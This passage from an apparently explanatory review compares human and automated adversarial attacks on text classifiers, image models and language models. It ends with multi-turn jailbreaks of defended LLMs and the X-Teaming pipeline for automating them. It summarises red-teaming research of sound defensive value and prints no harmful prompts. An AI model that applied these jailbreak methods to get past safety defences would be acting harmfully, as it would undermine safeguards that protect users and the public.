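These averages exclude queries from failed attempts. People had many more failed attempts than TextFooler did, and theirs took 17.5 queries on average. If we use the published averages to estimate the total queries for all 170 reviews and divide by the number of valid successes, people used about 50 queries per valid success and TextFooler about 570. By this measure, TextFooler needed 11 times as many queries as people, rather than 47 times.

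The query count for people also excludes the queries used to colour the words. To measure a word's saliency, the interface replaced it with a meaningless token and compared the model's confidence before and after, which takes one query per word. The insomnia review has about 85 words, so colouring it once takes about 85 queries, and recolouring it after each of ten changes would take another 850. TextFooler also starts by ranking words in a similar way, and its count includes those queries. Including them for people would remove most, or perhaps all, of their advantage over TextFooler, though SememePSO would still use far more queries than people.

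No one limited the programs to the number of queries a person could manage, either. TextFooler used 515 queries, and its success rate after 20 or 100 is unknown. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it in future work. They also point out that comparing success rates is unfair to people, who cannot make thousands of attempts on each review.

The experiment compares people with programs that, like them, had no access to gradients. A gradient attack such as HotFlip would have been harder to beat on number of queries. It can rank all possible swaps after a single query, so human search is not the only method that needs few queries.

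The number of queries matters to an attacker if a company limits or monitors access to its model, but time matters more to someone with a copy of the model. Participants spent an average of 111 minutes on the four reviews in the final task, or nearly half an hour per review. At 50 queries a second, TextFooler would need about ten seconds per review and SememePSO 47 minutes. Each participant earned $12.40 for all four tasks, which comes to about $11 for every valid adversarial example.

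### How did people choose their words?

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) went back to the reviews that had kept their sentiment and looked at the words people had replaced. The reviews came from what was then the only collection of word-swap attacks made by people.

All five attackers tended to replace words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". People's replacements were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the originals, and TextFooler's about 12 times rarer (converted from the study's logarithms). A defence that looks for unusually rare words would therefore have less evidence for detecting a person's changes. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than every program's except Genetic's, and people changed emotionally loaded words slightly more often.

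People seem to have chosen which words to change mostly without following the coloured saliency display. If they had followed it, they would have replaced the most salient words first, but the correlation between a word's saliency and its place in the order of changes was only −0.05. The display did mark useful words, since reviews in which people had changed more salient words fooled the model somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers could not tell whether people had looked at the display at all.

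### Gradients as an aid to a human editor

A gradient can supply the saliency of every word at once. If v is a word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model, and g is the gradient of the model's score with respect to v, there are two common ways to turn g into a saliency:

- the product g · v, which estimates how far the score would fall if v were set to zero, as a stand-in for deleting the word;
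- the length ‖g‖, which measures how sensitive the score is to any small change in v.

The product of v and g can be small even when the length of g is large. For example, if v = (2, 1) and g = (0.3, −0.5), the product is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so deleting the word should make little difference. But the length of g is about 0.58, so replacing the word with the right one could make a large difference. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, showed the product to people writing quiz questions. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, showed the length to people trying to get violent text past a filter, and also gave them a tool that suggested words.

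Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a classifier that read three sentences from a story and a one-sentence continuation, then scored how likely the continuation was to introduce an injury. They set the rejection threshold at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was so low that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. An attacker had to write a passage with a clear injury that scored below the threshold. Attackers who used the tool started from an existing violent passage but could rewrite all of it, so they were making unrestricted adversarial inputs rather than small perturbations.

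The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When the attacker clicked on a word, a second language model proposed replacements that would fit, and the tool ranked them by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The attacker decided which to accept and whether the passage still described an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues published the log of one such attack, on a passage in which someone looks for a survivor among the bodies in a ruined building:

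| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Starting text | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words, with a few repairs by hand | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many more suggested words | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | Attacker adds a clause | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Suggested words in the new clause | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | Attacker rewrites the ending | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | Suggested words in the new ending | 0.0034 |
| 3:50 | Final edits of both kinds | 0.002 |

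Most of the large drops in the score came from suggested words. Twice the attacker added or rewrote text by hand, which raised the score, and then used the suggestions to lower it again. The suggestions also made the prose stranger. By the end, it described the bodies as "mummified" and the building as a "maze".

In a small experiment, the team timed how long contractors took to find one adversarial example with and without the tool. They tested the original classifier and one that they had trained on three earlier batches of attacks. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

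| Classifier | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool shortened the search by 35% on the original classifier and 41% on the trained one. The contractors had both the highlighting and the suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the gradient contributed. The ranked suggestions came from running the classifier on each candidate, which needs no gradient, and they may account for most of the gain.

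Ordinary testing reveals little about such failures. On about 100,000 passages not written as attacks, the original classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries, yet a contractor without the tool could break it in 20 minutes. The adversarially trained classifier took twice as long to break but also missed 2, so this test could not distinguish the two.

### Why a program could not judge the injuries

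If the tool had automatically accepted its own best suggestion at every step, it could have lowered the injury score by removing the injury, which is the easiest way to lower it. The only program available to check whether the injury was still there was the classifier under attack. Ziegler and colleagues note that if a language model could judge this better than their best classifier, they could extract its knowledge and use that as the new classifier.

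The team tried to get around this by training two classifiers on different data and rewarding a language model for writing passages on which the two disagreed. At least one classifier had to be wrong about each such passage. But the mistake was often a false alarm about a harmless passage, and the team wanted passages describing injuries that a classifier had missed. The language model also kept producing similar passages.

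Labellers had to judge whether each passage contained an injury, and they did not always agree with the attackers. Attackers were supposed to submit only passages that they believed contained an injury, but labellers found one in 46% of the 1,492 training-set passages that people had written without the tool. Two labellers disagreed with each other on 10.2% of the adversarial test passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

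Contractors also tended to find mild or indirect cases, especially against the trained classifiers. Many of these passages only implied an injury, for example by revealing that a relative had died in the past. One of the researchers spent about an hour with the tool and found a much more serious failure, a continuation in which a man's heart explodes and he dies at once, followed by a rambling clause about camouflaged ships. How long it takes to find a failure therefore depends on who is looking and how serious the failure must be. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a retrospective by the same team, reports that the team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, but did not succeed.

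### Questions for machines to get wrong

Wallace and colleagues recruited Quizbowl question writers, who already had a clear idea of what makes a question fair. In Quizbowl, an American student competition, a question is a paragraph of clues that run from obscure to obvious, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers worked, a screen showed the target system's five best guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. Over two rounds, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search engine and 406 against a neural network.

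Experienced players then answered 60 of these questions mixed with 60 from a high-school national championship. They got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, and interrupted earlier on the new ones, so the writers had not fooled the machines simply by making the questions harder. But a network that none of the first-round writers had seen fell from 54.1% accuracy on regular questions to 32.4% on theirs. The strongest Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475 points to 200 on regular questions, but it lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on questions written to defeat the search engine.

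The question writers did much more than swap words. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased a familiar clue, 26% used clues that were absent from the training data and 25% required several steps of reasoning. One writer asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The system had learned to connect the Spartans with the battle and answered "Battle of Thermopylae" instead of 450. A word-swapping program could not have produced this question, because it requires a new fact built from an old one. The researchers also tried an existing paraphrasing program on Quizbowl paragraphs, but only 3% of its paraphrases were valid.

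The highlighting helped in some cases. One author saw that the search engine was relying on "ellipse" and "parabola" to recognise conic sections and replaced them with a clue about the volume of a cone. The engine then gave the wrong answer, "sphere". Another author edited the highlighted words at every step, failed each time and gave up. In interviews, several authors said the interface was most useful for learning which clues the machine could already match to an answer. Like the reviewers' colours, the highlighting seems to have been more useful for learning about the model than for choosing which words to change.

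Whether the questions fooled other models also depended on which model the writers saw. Questions written to fool the search engine also fooled both neural networks, but those written to fool a neural network had little effect on the search engine.

### What happens over repeated rounds?

If developers retrain a model on the failures that people find, the next group of people should have to work harder to fool it. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, tested this on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would mislabel. They saw the model's probabilities after every attempt, and could try up to five times per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.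 Other people then checked the label of each statement that had fooled the model.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

The error columns show percentages of all the statements written. The first round used BERT and later rounds used a group of stronger RoBERTa models, so the jump in difficulty after round 1 reflects both a better model and better training data. Round 3 also added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate kept falling, to 6.9%.

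Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and about half in each of the next two. Similarly, 58% of human successes in the film-review study kept the review's sentiment, and labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten passages. In all three studies, people trying to fool a model misjudged whether their examples were valid so often that their unchecked success rate was roughly double the real one.

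The failures were partly specific to the model that people had attacked. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa got 20.4% of the third round's test questions right, while BERT, normally the weaker model, got 33.4%, about the same as random guessing (33%). *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports that such test sets are harder for models in general, but usually hardest for the model the writers were trying to fool. Scores on human-written attacks therefore cannot be used to rank models unless people attacked all of them.

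*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks. Confirmed errors made up 33% of the examples for inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech, but the models and interfaces differed too much to compare the tasks. The hate-speech project ran four rounds with trained analysts, and the model's error rate fell as it was trained on their attacks. In the sentiment task, people who edited an existing sentence produced more varied attacks than people who wrote from scratch. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that the method is expensive. A checked example for *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1, twice as much as one for an older collection of ordinary examples, and the cost is likely to rise as models improve and more attempts fail.

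*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran for twenty rounds, enough to show a longer trend. The task used only ten passages and two labels so that a model could improve quickly. One group of workers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without seeing any model. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The share that fooled the retrained model fell over time, while the share that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level, so tired or careless workers are unlikely to explain the fall.

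For the first four rounds, ordinary statements, written without a model, were the best training data. By round 20, a model trained on attacks against the changing model made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts than a model trained on ordinary statements. The model trained on attacks answered 84.4% correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. The attacks cost about twice as much per example, but adding more ordinary statements had stopped helping much. On two established test sets with other passages, data from all three groups led to about the same accuracy, which was no better than before the 20 rounds.

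## Can people find image failures that small-perturbation attacks do not look for?

People can find image failures that small-perturbation attacks exclude, sometimes in very few tries. Researchers got a classifier to label a grey whale a great white shark by pasting a baseball into the photograph. Others got the label "iPod" for a meerkat by writing that word across the picture. An attack that may change each pixel by only 8/255 cannot produce either image. When researchers later allowed larger changes, gradient-based programs found failures similar to several kinds that people had found. But a person usually had to notice first what kind of change was worth allowing.

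Most of these finds came from a *search by hypothesis*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Inspect what the model has learned, or look at some of its mistakes.
2. Guess a false association, such as "a shiny metal cylinder counts as evidence of a scuba diver".
3. Make or find an image that should cause an error if the guess is right.
4. Run the model on it and refine the guess.

The Quizbowl writers in the previous section worked similarly. A good guess about what makes a model fail can apply to thousands of images, whereas PGD normally computes a new perturbation for each one.

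### Reading a map of the network

The baseball came from an *activation atlas*, a map of the visual features inside a network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made one for the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million training images through the network and recorded its *activations*, the strengths of its internal responses, at one random position in each image. A program placed similar activations close together, divided the map into cells and, for each cell, drew a picture that would produce the cell's average activation.

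The program also estimated how strongly each activation supports each label:

support for label c = h · ∇Z_c,

where h is the list of activations, Z_c is the logit of label c, and the gradient is taken with respect to h. Suppose h = (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.4, 0.2) for "scuba diver" and (0.1, 0.3) for "snorkel". The support is 1.4 for "scuba diver" and 0.6 for "snorkel", so this feature helps to tip the network towards "scuba diver".

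When the researchers compared the labels "snorkel" and "scuba diver", they saw a round, shiny, metallic feature on the scuba diver side of the map that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They guessed that the network was using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks, and tested this by pasting a similar object into a photograph of a snorkeller. In another example, one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a whale changed the top label to "great white shark", but a larger one changed it to "baseball", which is a reasonable label for that image. Adding noodles to a frying pan to get the label "wok" worked less well.

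For each pair of labels, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the label of about two in five images to the intended one, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also compared each patch with one of random noise to check whether it worked only by covering the original object. These rates are for selected examples on one network, and they say that many comparisons between labels reveal no such patch.

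They also say that *adversarial patches*, whose pixels a program optimises freely, work much more reliably. So a gradient attack can cause this kind of error if it is allowed to add a patch. But people may not learn from the resulting pattern that baseballs are a problem, because the usual loss doesn't measure whether a person can describe the cause. Gradients also helped to find the baseball. The program used them to draw the atlas pictures and estimate the support for each label, and people then interpreted the results.

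### Writing the wrong word on an object

CLIP, a model that links images and text, can partly read. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found internal units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). One unit responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man (OpenAI, *Multimodal neurons*).

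Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text. Chelsea Voss then tested the idea. The team stuck wrong labels on everyday objects and found that this often changed the classification. They called these *typographic attacks*, and OpenAI notes that the attacks require nothing more advanced than pen and paper.

To measure the effect of added text, researchers used a program to write the same text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 test images. An attack counted as successful only if the intended wrong label became the model's top answer. Without added text, CLIP with a trained classifier on top labelled 74.2% of images correctly.

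| Intended label | Text | Pixels changed | Success | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% | Inspecting units |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% | Trying label names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% | Inspecting units |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% | Inspecting units |

Three of these texts came from people looking for units that seemed sensitive to particular words. For example, the unit for piggy banks also responded to "price" and "cheap". The fourth came from a brute-force search for short label names that worked as attacks by themselves. That search also found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library". Four selected successes cannot show which approach is better, but they do show that once someone had noticed that CLIP responds to written words in images, a program could find effective words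 without any analysis of the units.

These attacks are clearly valid, since anyone can see that a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it is still a chihuahua. The usual L-infinity limit excludes them because the letters change some pixels a lot, although a limit on the number of changed pixels could allow them. Goh and colleagues describe their best result, 97% success with about 7% of pixels changed, as competitive with published results for adversarial patches on a different model. A gradient attack allowed to change a similar area can therefore also cause wrong labels reliably, but this comparison does not show whether it would ever produce a readable word.

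### From a synthetic patch to a natural object

A *copy/paste attack* inserts one natural image into another, as with the baseball. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a gradient attack to suggest what to paste. Their program didn't optimise pixels directly. It adjusted the internal values of an image generator, which tends to produce recognisable shapes and textures. In simplified form, it minimised the average of

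L(f(A(x, δ)), t) + R(A(x, δ)),

where δ is the change to the generator's values, A inserts the generated feature into image x, L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label t, and R penalises rough, noisy patterns. Extra terms could penalise features that looked unrealistic or resembled the target. By averaging over many source images and positions, the program looked for a feature that would work generally.

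Patches generated to make the classifier mistake a bee for a fly contained coloured circles. The researchers thought these resembled a traffic light, so they pasted a photograph of one next to a bee. The classifier had labelled the original image a bee with 55% confidence, and it labelled the altered image a fly with 97% confidence. For all but one of their copy/paste examples, the researchers tried at most ten natural patches. That is a short search, but the gradient-generated patches had already narrowed it considerably. The published examples show the six source images, out of 50, on which each patch worked best, so they don't show a typical success rate.

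Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African elephant, using both their own approach and one inspired by activation atlases. The atlas-inspired approach gave them no useful idea, probably because the two animals share so many features. Their own approach searched for what would change the label of an Indian elephant in particular, rather than for everything associated with an African one.

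They then set out to remove the person. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, introduced SNAFUE, which works as follows:

1. Use gradients to make ten synthetic patches that turn a source label into a target label.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier and record the activations near its output.
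3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier itself associates with the target label.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source images and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Pasting every natural image into every source image would take about 13 million queries. The last step takes only 15,000 queries. The activations of the natural images need to be computed just once for all attacks.

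SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that its developers knew of, including three from the activation atlases. In most cases it chose objects similar to the ones people had chosen, and it also found new ones. This is the clearest evidence that a gradient-guided search could find these failures. Earlier researchers had supplied the nine pairs of labels, but in a larger test the program chose its own pairs by looking for labels that the classifier tended to confuse. For all but one of 5,000 pairs, it found a natural patch that worked on at least one source image.

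Only 963 of the best patches for the 5,000 pairs worked on at least half of the source images. Patches worked even less often when the labels were unrelated. When SNAFUE tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, though the synthetic patches usually did. Either SNAFUE overlooked suitable objects or few existed. If few existed, gradient-based attacks can find many failures here that a person pasting ordinary photographs can't.

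A person must still describe what SNAFUE's ten chosen images have in common. Casper and colleagues also report a test in which people used various tools to find *trojans*, hidden triggers that researchers had planted in a network. SNAFUE and the earlier feature-level attack were the most useful overall, and combining tools helped more than using any single one.

### Drawings that people can copy

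Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, used gradients to design attacks simple enough to draw by hand. Their program placed black curves on a photograph and moved each curve's four control points until the classifier made a mistake. Three curves have 24 coordinates, compared with the image's 150,528 colour values. Drawing a line normally involves a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a *differentiable rasteriser*, a drawing program that passes the gradient from the pixels back to the control points.

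Once a doodle worked, the program tried to make it smaller:

minimise the share of blackened pixels, subject to f(x with the doodle) ≠ y.

The error also had to persist under small random shifts and distortions of the curves, because people can't copy a line exactly. This is another use of expectation over transformation, the averaging method that defeats randomised defences.

Twenty people then copied the successful doodles using image editors on computers or tablets. The table gives the number of successes on 400 correctly classified photographs per network:

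| Network | Curves | Program's doodle worked | Human copy worked | Share of copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

The human participants received only doodles that had already worked and did no searching themselves, so they could not have scored higher than the program. Their lower totals therefore do not mean that people search less well.

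The researchers then searched for patterns in the doodles themselves. They noticed that three small circles could make the network classify a helicopter as an airplane, and that one curve on a leopard's body could make it classify the leopard as a mayfly. They used these patterns to draw new doodles on other photographs and again produced errors, but they showed only examples and gave no success rate. They could sometimes suggest a reason for an error, such as a doodle hiding the part of a crab that the network had relied on and leaving a leg that resembled an ant's.

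These rules seem to be specific to each network, because fewer than 30% of the doodles that worked on one of the two networks also worked on the other. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some doodles destroy what the image shows, so not every success is a valid adversarial example.

The program found no working set of three curves for 153 of the 400 ResNet-50 photographs, even with up to three random starting drawings. The researchers warn that this kind of optimisation easily gets stuck, so some of those photographs may have had successful doodles that the gradient search missed. Asking people to draw freely on the same 153 photographs, with the same limit of three thin curves, would have properly tested human search against gradient search.

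### Recognisable shapes in ordinary perturbations

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) show that ordinary gradient attacks may exploit meaningful features as well as noise, which makes the difference between them and human search less clear. They made perturbations for the same photograph on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of it for each network, and averaged all 2,700. If the noise in the perturbations is independent, averaging reduces it by a factor of √2,700, or about 52, while anything they have in common remains.

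For attacks without a chosen wrong label, the averaged perturbation often looked like a faint negative of the object in the photograph. Adding it reduced the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues called the *masking effect*. They strengthened 200 averaged perturbations to make them visible and asked people which of 20 kinds of object each had come from. People chose correctly 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. This test used the repeated version of FGSM, but averages from random-search methods such as Square Attack also showed the effect in a smaller sample.

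The recognisable areas were important to the attack. Four test networks correctly classified 81.8% of the original photographs. With changes of 0.02 per value (about five brightness levels), three gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 32–37% when they perturbed only the object and to 61–69% when they perturbed only the background, although the background covered a larger area. But the perturbation inside an object's outline also contains noise, so this comparison can't completely separate the effect of recognisable features from the effect of noise.

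Attacks aimed at a chosen label could also add features. For example, averaged perturbations gave a hen a larger, redder comb when the target was a cock. This *generation effect* was subtler and was hard to see when the original and target labels were unrelated, probably because the changes that turn a car into a snake differ between networks.

A single perturbation doesn't usually reveal any of this. When Menn and colleagues gave unaveraged perturbations to another network, it classified them as the original object about 5% of the time, no better than chance. A person who studied one PGD perturbation would probably learn little from it either. In averaged perturbations, however, a person can see part of what the attacks do, and could try to imitate it by fading the same features in a photo editor. Such an edit might even stay within a small limit on pixel changes, but the researchers did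 not test whether it would work.

### Looking for failures in unaltered photographs

People can search for failures without changing any pixels. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that helps people find groups of real photographs on which a model often fails. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion and runs the model on them. The user then marks a few of the model's answers as right or wrong, or marks the picture as irrelevant. In the next round, the tool searches for pictures that match both the description and the earlier failures.

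To do this, the tool uses CLIP to represent the description and a mixture of the failed images as two lists of numbers, q_text and q_fail. The new search query is

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) · q_fail + sin(λα) · q_text] / sin α,

where α is the angle between the two and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. When λ is near 0 the tool looks mostly for pictures like the failures, and when it is near 1 it mostly follows the description. A language model, GPT-3, also suggests new descriptions, and the user decides which are worth exploring.

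Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tested leading models for image classification, object detection and captioning. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same amount of time with a simpler version that only searched for images matching the description they typed. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two distinct groups of failures with the full tool, while only one did with the simpler version. For example, they found that a classifier tended to predict "microwave" when a banana lay on a kitchen counter, and that a commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

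Gao and colleagues also compared descriptions from AdaVision with those from DOMINO, a program that groups a classifier's errors on a fixed test set and writes a caption for each group. They retrieved new photographs for each description and measured how often the model failed:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| DOMINO, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
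| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The comparison favoured DOMINO in one respect, because it excluded DOMINO's captions that were nonsensical or described the wrong object. These made up 62% of the captions from one version of DOMINO and 33% from the other. However, DOMINO could learn only from errors in the ImageNet test set, while AdaVision's users could search billions of pictures. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six kinds of object. The result shows that this combination of people, retrieval and a huge collection works well. It does not show how much of the advantage came from human judgement, and neither method is a gradient attack.

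Small-perturbation attacks miss these failures because they search only close to a given picture. When a program retrieves a new photograph, it has no correct answer to check the model's output against, so the user has to judge whether the model has failed. AdaVision then trains small classifiers on the user's judgements to predict which other results are failures, so the user has to score only some of the results.

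The failures in each group also seem to have shared a cause that developers could fix. Training ViT-H/14 further on 600 of the AdaVision photographs raised its accuracy on new pictures from the same groups from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it only to 82.5%. Overall ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4% after training on the AdaVision photographs.

### Searches against newer vision-language models

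Later models that answer questions about pictures are also vulnerable to misleading text, and programs can now choose that text. According to *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), earlier researchers misled such models with text the models had generated themselves. The paper also describes SceneTAP, which produces text that fits naturally into a scene and still works under real-world conditions. These methods automate much of the guessing that people did when they attacked CLIP.

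The choice of words affects how well a typographic attack works. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, studied an attacker who must use a different text on every image to avoid attracting attention. Matching texts to images by their similarity improved attack success on CLIP by 21% over random choices. Similarities computed with CLIP also helped against another model, InstructBLIP. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports a defense that needs no retraining and improves robustness by up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet with added text.

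A person with an idea about how models see can still find a failure. Eric Lu designed Decoy Font, in which each letter has a sharp outline that spells one message and soft shading that spells another. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used the font to make 300 images and tested ten people and six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read the whole shaded message in 96.3% of cases. No model did so in more than 1%, even when the models were told that there were two messages and that they should ignore the outlines.

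When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read between 94% and 100% of the shaded messages. So the models could recognise the shaded letters, but not when the sharp outlines were present. The participants saw the images at both sizes, so the small versions may have helped some of them read the large ones.

Lu designed the font deliberately rather than finding it through an interactive search, and İncidelen and colleagues did not run a gradient attack for comparison. Small-perturbation attacks would exclude these images too. Given the font, a program could vary the strength of the outlines and shading, but it would need a way to check that people could still read both messages. The failure may be easy to fix, since a system that also examined a shrunken copy of each image would probably find the hidden text.

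## Do people still beat automated attacks on language models?

In 2024, experienced people beat the standard automated attacks on language models by a wide margin. A year later, the gap was much smaller. On one set of 29 tasks, the human participants together solved all of them and an automated search solved 69%. But of the three people who tried every task, only one did better than the search.

Almost all the inputs in these experiments are unrestricted adversarial inputs, so we can learn little from the results about whether people or automated attacks are better at finding small perturbations. Most of the automated attacks also don't use gradients, so beating them doesn't show that people can beat gradient-based attacks.

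### Conversations against single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave people and programs the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Both attacked versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with different defences. RR disrupts the model's internal activations when harmful content appears. LAT trains the model against attacks on those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

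The people were experienced *red-teamers*, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most had tested at least three leading language models before release. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first red-teamer got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

On the automated side were six attacks with their default settings. GCG, which uses gradients to choose token swaps, and AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based method, had access to the model's weights. The other four saw only its outputs. The researchers also counted how often at least one of the six succeeded:

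| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of the six programs | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |

Against three defences, people's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth defence, CYGNET. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the developers may have used different settings.

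The people and the programs also worked under different conditions. Every program had to succeed with a single message, but people could hold a conversation, and 91.6% of their successes took more than one turn. People could also choose between three settings for how random the model's replies were. They adapted to each defence, while the programs ran with the same settings throughout. In a survey afterwards, some red-teamers wrote that a trick they had relied on against CYGNET hardly worked against LAT, so they had looked for another.

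Other differences favoured the automated attacks. The two gradient attacks had access to the model's weights, unlike the people. The checks on human successes were also stricter. GPT-4o made the last check and rejected between 6% and 12% of the human successes that reviewers had already approved.

In a second test, people tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone *machine unlearning*, a procedure meant to remove such knowledge. They had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours on 43 questions, an average of more than five hours each. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, but lower than their rate against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suggest that this task may require technical training, which their red-teamers lacked.

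The experiment does not show how much of the human advantage came from skill and how much from the extra turns. Separating the two would require testing people who can send only one message, or automated attacks that can hold a conversation. Li and colleagues proposed both for future work. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful request, because its code was not yet public.

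### Programs that hold conversations

Researchers soon built more programs of this kind. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divided the human attacker's work among several language models:

1. A planner writes up to 50 plans, each with a persona, a setting and a route from a harmless topic to the harmful request.
2. An attacker follows one plan and writes each message after reading the target's latest reply.
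3. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).
4. If the score falls, an optimiser rewrites the last message. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

The optimiser uses a technique called "textual gradient descent", but no derivative is involved. A language model criticises the message in words and then revises it, so X-Teaming is not a gradient attack. It achieved higher success rates on HarmBench than the earlier methods:

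| Attack | Messages per attempt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | One | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| PAIR | One | 39.0% | 18.7% |
| Crescendo | Several | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| ActorAttack | Several | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| X-Teaming | Several | 94.3% | 85.5% |

GPT-4o's weights are private, so the GCG result for that model must come from suffixes tuned on other models. With a larger budget, X-Teaming also reached a 96.2% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist harmful conversations, its success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, and did not improve with 50.

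Rahman and colleagues did not test X-Teaming on the three defences in the table of human results, so their figures do not show directly that it matches the 2024 red-teamers. Nasr and colleagues did attack one of those defences, RR, under its published name, Circuit Breakers. Their automated attacker, trained by trial and error, succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried, whereas people had succeeded on 51.7%. The test settings were not identical, but the defence clearly had weaknesses that a program could find. The program tried one complete text after another instead of building up a conversation, so a long conversation was not needed to find them.

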